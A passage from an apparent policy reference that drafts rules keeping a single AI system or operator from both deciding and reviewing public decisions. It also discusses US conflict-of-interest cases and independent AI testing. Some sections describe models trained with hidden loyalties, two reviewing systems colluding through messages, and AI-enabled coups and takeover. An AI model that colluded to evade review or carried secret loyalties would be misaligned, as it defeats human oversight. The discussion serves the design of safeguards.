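> 6. Each office must publish which systems it uses. Anyone affected by a decision may challenge a breach, and the auditor may do so without a complaint.
> 7. A review that breaches this rule has no effect, and the reviewing office must repeat it with a person or system that complies. The operator must replace one of the two systems within 30 days.

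Paragraph 1 allows one system to draft regulations and apply them. It uses wording that would have covered Canada's acting ministers, because offices often describe a new system as a trial. Paragraph 3 uses a share of missed errors instead of a correlation, since a judge can understand "more than half" without a statistician. The choice of half is a judgement about how much a second check should be worth. A limit of one quarter would be safer, but it would probably force most offices to use human reviewers.

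Choosing a remedy is easier for AI systems than it was for people. Removing software from a post deters nobody, so the consequences have to fall on the operator. Cancelling the defective reviews does that, and it is more practical here than in the case of Senator Graham's court because a compliant system could repeat 4,000 reviews in a day. A new review could not undo quarrying that had already taken place, so the court would need power to stop work while the system reviewed the permits again.

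Paragraph 6 gives the villagers the same kind of personal stake that Airman Lane had, which lets them go to court. They could not use it without the published list, because nothing in the rejection of an appeal shows which model produced the decision.

### How the clause could fail

A small test can give a false result. If the ministry's system makes errors on 10 per cent of cases, 1,000 test cases yield about 100 errors. If the court's system misses 50 of them, the true share it misses could easily be anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent. If the ministry's system improves and its error rate falls to 1 per cent, the same test yields about ten errors, too few to reliably tell a good reviewer from a bad one. The auditor would then need about 10,000 cases for the original precision, and the test would become more expensive each year as systems became more accurate.

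An average can also hide a system's failure on one type of case. Suppose 20 of the ministry's 100 errors concern quarries above underground water, and the court's system misses all of them, along with 8 of the other 80. It has missed 28 per cent and passes easily, but villages that drink from wells have no working review. Hossain and colleagues found a related problem. Errors concentrated in one group of judges lowered the overall correlation while majority decisions became less reliable. The auditor should set a separate limit for each important type of case.

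Paragraph 3 sets no limit on false alarms. A reviewing system that cancelled every permit would pass because it would miss none of the ministry's errors, and one that decided by coin toss would miss about half and might pass too. The rule also needs a standard for accuracy on lawful permits. Without one, an office could satisfy the letter of the clause by deliberately buying a bad system.

Suppliers sometimes update their products without changing the name. A court could pass the test in March with one set of weights and be using another by May. The clause would work better if any change to the weights or the instructions ended the approval, though that might discourage a court from installing a fix.

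Two systems that err independently could still cooperate if they exchanged messages, as the treasurer and commissioner could in the tax example. Testing whether their errors are independent would not detect this cooperation. A drafter can reduce this risk by letting the reviewing system receive evidence but no free text from the system under review.

A breach is hardest to detect when it happens outside any official system. Suppose the court replaces its software with human judges, and one of them has sixty appeals to finish by Friday. She pastes the files into a chatbot on her own phone and follows its advice. The chatbot may run on the same model that granted the permits, but the court's published list would show that a person reviewed the appeals.

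## Writing an equivalent rule for the companies and people who run AI

Suppose the ministry and the land court in Marta Lind's country both obey the rule on AI systems. One model decides permits and a different one decides appeals, and the auditor has found that they rarely make the same mistakes. But one company, Norrast, runs both. Norrast signs a contract with the country's largest quarry firm, and an engineer adds a line to both systems' instructions telling them to treat that firm's land surveys as reliable.

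The systems are as different as before, but both will now accept a false survey from that firm, so its unlawful applications can get through both checks. The draft clause for AI systems does not prevent this, because it stops an office from instructing the system that reviews it, and Norrast is not an office.

A rule therefore has to cover operators too. They can end up on both sides of a check when an official also works for an AI company or owns part of one, when a company is a supplier to the body that regulates or judges it, or when a developer tests its own systems.

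### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve without requiring them to leave their companies. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as part-time senior advisers. Shyam Sankar was chief technology officer of Palantir, a data and AI company with large military contracts, and Andrew Bosworth held the same post at Meta. Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI, advised the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

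Critics of the reserve officers in Congress feared that the president could put pressure on legislators through their commissions. With these executives, the worry is that a company could influence the Army. A part-time officer of Sankar's rank earns roughly $10,000 a year, which he pledged to donate to an Army charity. He reportedly holds Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. A 1 per cent rise in their value would equal about 200 years of his reserve pay. A rule modelled on the British office of profit would miss his main financial interest, which is his Palantir holdings.

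The Army's assurances seem to have changed. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (Military.com, 2025) found that the four executives would not recuse themselves from their companies' business with the Defense Department and that there was almost no systematic oversight. An Army spokesman responded that they made no purchasing decisions. A year later, another spokesman told Business Insider that recusal from any matter affecting members' financial interests "is mandatory".

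Both statements can be true, because an officer may have to stay out of an Army decision about Palantir while remaining free, as an executive, to sell to the Army. Recusal also works best for decisions about a particular company, such as a contract. The members have advised on investment in the defence industry and on strategies for autonomous systems. That advice could shape what the Army buys for years without any of them taking part in a contract decision.

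By June 2026 three more executives had joined, making seven. The Navy was starting a similar programme, as Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* reports. A watchdog group, the Democracy Defenders Fund, had asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

### The White House adviser's waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and remained a partner in Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the terms of this arrangement in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025). Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, of which at least $85 million was his own. He kept some hard-to-sell stakes in crypto companies, which made up less than 3.8 per cent of his investments.

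The White House gave David Sacks a waiver to work on crypto policy in March 2025, and another that covered AI. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a newspaper investigation, reported that he still had hundreds of technology investments. Sacks rejected its account.

He could keep both roles because he was a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who may work at most 130 days a year. In September 2025 Warren and colleagues wrote to ask him how many days he had served (Senator Warren's office, 2025). He stepped down in March 2026, telling Bloomberg that his time in that status had ended, Reuters reported. He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen, according to the Daily Signal. In September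 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called Sacks a top Trump adviser on AI.

### Recusal and waiver under section 208

The main American law on these conflicts is section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, a criminal statute. It bars executive-branch staff from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they have a financial interest in it. The interests of a spouse, minor child, business partner or outside employer also count. Violations can bring criminal and civil penalties, according to the advocacy group Democracy Forward (2026). The law does not apply to the president, the vice president, members of Congress or federal judges.

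So the statute doesn't forbid anyone to hold two positions. It works case by case, as recusal does for judges, and covers only "particular matters", which under government ethics rules don't include broad policy that affects a large and varied group of people. Much of the advice an executive in uniform might give therefore falls outside the statute.

Recusal fails for someone like Sacks for the same reason it failed for Lind. An adviser on AI with investments across the AI industry would have to step aside from most of the job. Under the statute, the official who made the appointment may instead grant a waiver after finding that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the person's integrity. Members of advisory committees can get a different waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

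The "not so substantial" test is weak when the appointee is very rich. Suppose one official has savings of $1 million and another has $1 billion, and each keeps 3 per cent in AI shares. The first has $30,000 at stake and the second $30 million. Both would lose the same share of what they own, so the second is arguably no easier to sway. But young technology companies can grow enormously. If the billionaire's AI shares rise tenfold because of a friendly policy, they go from 3 per cent of the fortune to nearly a quarter.

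The bigger weakness is that the White House itself decided to waive the rule for its own adviser. According to the waiver, the agency had to consult the Office of Government Ethics but made the final decision. Warren complained that nobody outside could check the figures because the adviser's financial disclosure was confidential. Prosecutors who answer to the same president would have to bring any criminal case.

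Congress has imposed an outright bar on members of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones. They may not have a financial interest in companies significantly involved in that industry, and nobody can waive this rule for them. They also may not hold another job. An outright bar removes the need to decide which matters are particular and which stakes are substantial. A similar bar would also have kept Sacks out of the White House, since he reportedly did not want to give up Craft Ventures.

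His admirers would count that as a loss, and so might some of the Army's critics. Nearly two dozen officials and analysts spoke to Military.com about the executives. They broadly supported bringing such people in, but most criticised how the Army had done it.

### Companies that supply their own regulator

Accountants have faced a similar conflict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids a firm that audits a listed company to sell that company certain services at the same time. The list covers:

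- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- internal audit
- management or human resources
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services and expert work unrelated to the audit
- anything else the audit regulator adds

An auditor that kept a client's books or ran one of its departments would be checking its own work. An audit firm may provide tax advice and other services not on the list if the client's audit committee, made up of independent directors, approves them first. The partner in charge must also hand the audit to another partner after five years. The firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

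There is less evidence for the list than its fame suggests. Roberta Romano's *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) reviewed some two dozen studies, most of which found no link between auditors selling other services to their clients and worse audits. But lenient audits are hard to detect from outside, so the studies could easily have missed them. The list's form is useful to a drafter because it settles in advance what is barred, as Britain's schedule of forbidden posts does.

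An AI version of the rule would name the services that affect a regulator's judgement. A company should not draft rules for its own regulator, screen the incident reports the regulator receives, supply the software that scores the regulator's safety tests or lend it staff. Transcription and translation tools could stay on an approval list. Even these tools need care, because a regulator that runs its whole office on one company's assistant will hesitate to suspend that company.

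The government bodies that deal with AI companies can have few staff and little money. CNN reported that America's AI-testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, had roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million a year. The centre tests models under agreements with their developers, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

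Some officials wanted to route the testing through the National Security Agency instead. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview, a powerful model made by Anthropic. An agency that relies on a model has a reason not to find it dangerous. Other parts of the government had a reason to find it dangerous, because the defence secretary had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Anthropic's rivals could have complained of bias if the NSA did the testing, as could Anthropic if one of those other parts did.

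### Developers who test their own systems

AI companies run most of the safety tests on their own models and publish the results. They know the models best, and nobody else can test an unreleased one without their help. They also lose money if a test delays a release.

Recent rules encourage AI developers to use outside evaluators but don't always require it. Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless they searched and found nobody qualified or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they can comply by disclosing that they used none.

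An evaluator that the developer picks and pays may lose its next contract if it reports truthfully. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a fix for the same problem in pollution audits, which factories hired private firms to carry out. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some readings. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

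The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment alone achieved. Rechecking would also be harder for AI. A second inspector can put a probe in a chimney, but inspectors may not agree on how to measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Still, a drafter could easily copy the trial's changes to assignment and payment.

An evaluator can be independent of developers and still answer to someone with an interest in the result. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that in June 2026 officials told the Commerce Department's AI-testing centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. A letter on the website of Senator Budd's office (2026) defended the centre's work, including its public comparisons of Chinese and American models. By November, the centre's staff had been asked to report informally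 to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The form of the request matters more than the reason for it, because an informal instruction leaves a court or a committee little to examine.

### Spreading control over AI

The argument for separating operators is strongest where AI systems replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. AI systems loyal to one person would remove that limit. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that a company's head could build secret loyalties into AI systems, that each generation of AI could pass these on to the next, and that a few people could have sole access to the most capable models.

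They want developers to write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions, let several outside groups test whether the models follow those rules, and audit the models for hidden loyalties. Developers should also share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole access to them. Governments should buy AI from more than one provider and let no single person direct a centralised national project. The two government proposals closely resemble an incompatibility rule.

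Some readers of the summary doubted that leaders would apply the proposals in good faith. A president who fears a coup may put allies in charge of the AI companies, so that any coup would be on the president's side. The proposals carry this risk because a government that supervises AI companies gains influence over them. This is a reason to prefer rules that take a power away from everyone, such as a ban on one operator running both sides of a check, over rules that give someone the job of supervising.

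Another reader feared that preventing coups could make AI systems more likely to seize control themselves. If a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, a measure that raises the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point must lower the risk of a human takeover by more than ten points to be worthwhile. Someone replied that each measure does need checking for this, but that many, such as audits for hidden loyalties, help with both risks.

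Sharing access to a dangerous model has its own risk, because someone can steal the model from any new holder. It can also let one company choose the holders. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* credits Anthropic with acting responsibly when it released its Mythos model to selected partners, but notes that the company decided by its own criteria whom to trust.

### Counting the suppliers

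Suppose a government must buy AI for drafting rules, deciding cases and reviewing decisions from three different suppliers. If four suppliers qualify, it has four choices for drafting, three for deciding and two for reviewing, or 24 possible arrangements. With three qualified suppliers there are 6, and with two there are none.

If only review has to be different, as in the draft clause for AI systems, the numbers are kinder.

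| Suppliers that qualify | Ways to fill all three tasks with different suppliers | Ways if only review must differ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

The rule can also raise prices. Suppose four suppliers charge 10, 11, 13 and 16 million crowns per task, whichever task it is. The cheapest supplier would do all three tasks for 30 million. Using a different supplier for each task would cost 34 million, about 13 per cent more, while separating only review would cost 31 million, about 3 per cent more.

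If a rule requires three suppliers and only three qualify, each knows the government can't do without it. Any of them can raise its price until human staff become cheaper. Losing one in a quarrel would also make the rule impossible to obey, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how suddenly a government can drop a leading company as a supplier.

Ownership ties can reduce the number of independent suppliers. Three developers, including Microsoft and Google, signed testing agreements in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed in 2024. If each of three tasks must go to a different supplier, these five could fill them in 60 ways. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google has one in Anthropic. If the rule counts each pair as one operator, three operators remain, and they could fill the tasks in 6 ways.

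Models whose weights anyone can download would lengthen the list again. A court that runs such a model on its own machines is its own operator, and the developer cannot instruct, update or withdraw the court's copy. The best of these models are some months behind the best closed ones, but that lag is acceptable for quarry appeals. The developer could have trained a hidden loyalty into the weights before release, so the court would still need the audit.

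### A draft clause for operators

This text was also drafted for this reference, and no legislature has adopted it. It is meant to accompany the clause for AI systems.

> 1. Nobody may hold a public post that involves regulating, testing, buying or judging AI systems, or privately advising on those tasks, while working for an AI company or owning a stake in one. Stakes held by a spouse or minor child count, but shares held through a broad investment fund do not.
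> 2. No company may supply a listed service to a public body that regulates, tests or judges it. The listed services include drafting rules, screening reports, scoring tests and lending staff, and the national auditor may add others. Access to a model solely for testing is not a service.
> 3. The same operator may not run both a system that makes decisions and the system that reviews them. Two companies count as one operator if either owns 5% or more of the other, or if one can change or withdraw the other's models.
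> 4. If the law requires a safety test, the developer's own results are not enough. The auditor chooses an outside evaluator by lot from a qualified list and pays it from a levy on developers. The evaluator must publish its findings and may not sell the developer anything else for two years before or after the test.
> 5. If too few suppliers qualify, people must do the reviewing.
> 6. Nobody may waive these rules. A person in breach must give up one position within 90 days or lose the public post, and may take no part in AI matters in the meantime. A review done in breach has no effect, and anyone affected by it, a rival supplier or the auditor may challenge it.

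Paragraph 1 covers a spouse's shares but not a spouse's job, so nobody has to give up a career because of a marriage. Paragraph 4 borrows random assignment and payment from a central fund from the Gujarat audit experiment, and the ban on side services from Sarbanes-Oxley.

| Case | Treatment in the United States | Under the draft clause |
|---|---|---|
| Sankar, Palantir executive and Army adviser | Keeps both, with recusal | Must choose one |
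| Sacks as White House adviser, 2025 | Kept some investments under waivers | Must sell them and leave Craft Ventures, or decline the post |
| Zuckerberg and Huang on the science council | May serve | May serve if the council advises only in public |
| Former Anthropic researcher as head of the testing centre | Considered, then dropped | May serve after selling any Anthropic shares |
| National Security Agency using and testing Mythos | No general ban | May do both, unless Anthropic supplies a listed service |
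| Norrast running both of Lind's country's systems | No general ban | Must give up one |

Analysts at the security agency who use Mythos every day could also test it, because the list does not include ordinary working tools. Adding "any service the body could not easily replace" would close this gap, but the agency would then have to choose between relying on the model and testing it. Relying on it and letting another body do the testing is probably better, given how few bodies can do either job.

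The word "private" in paragraph 1 lets industry advise government through a council that publishes its advice, but bars a company's executive from giving the same advice behind closed doors as an officer. Sacks could co-chair the science council and keep his shares, but he could not also be the person the president calls about AI. No auditor can listen to those calls, so the rule would depend on someone in the White House being willing to report them.

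The clause also doesn't cover a promised job, so a regulator who expects to join Norrast next spring would comply as long as they hold no post or shares there now. Section 208 handles this better because it covers anyone with whom an official is negotiating employment. The drafter could add a cooling-off period, but a long one would drive away the people most able to test a frontier model. For example, this clause would allow the former Anthropic researcher to serve, but a two-year ban on hiring from industry would not. A ban on leaving for industry would do the testing centre less harm, provided it applies only to companies the official examined and the official receives a salary while it lasts.
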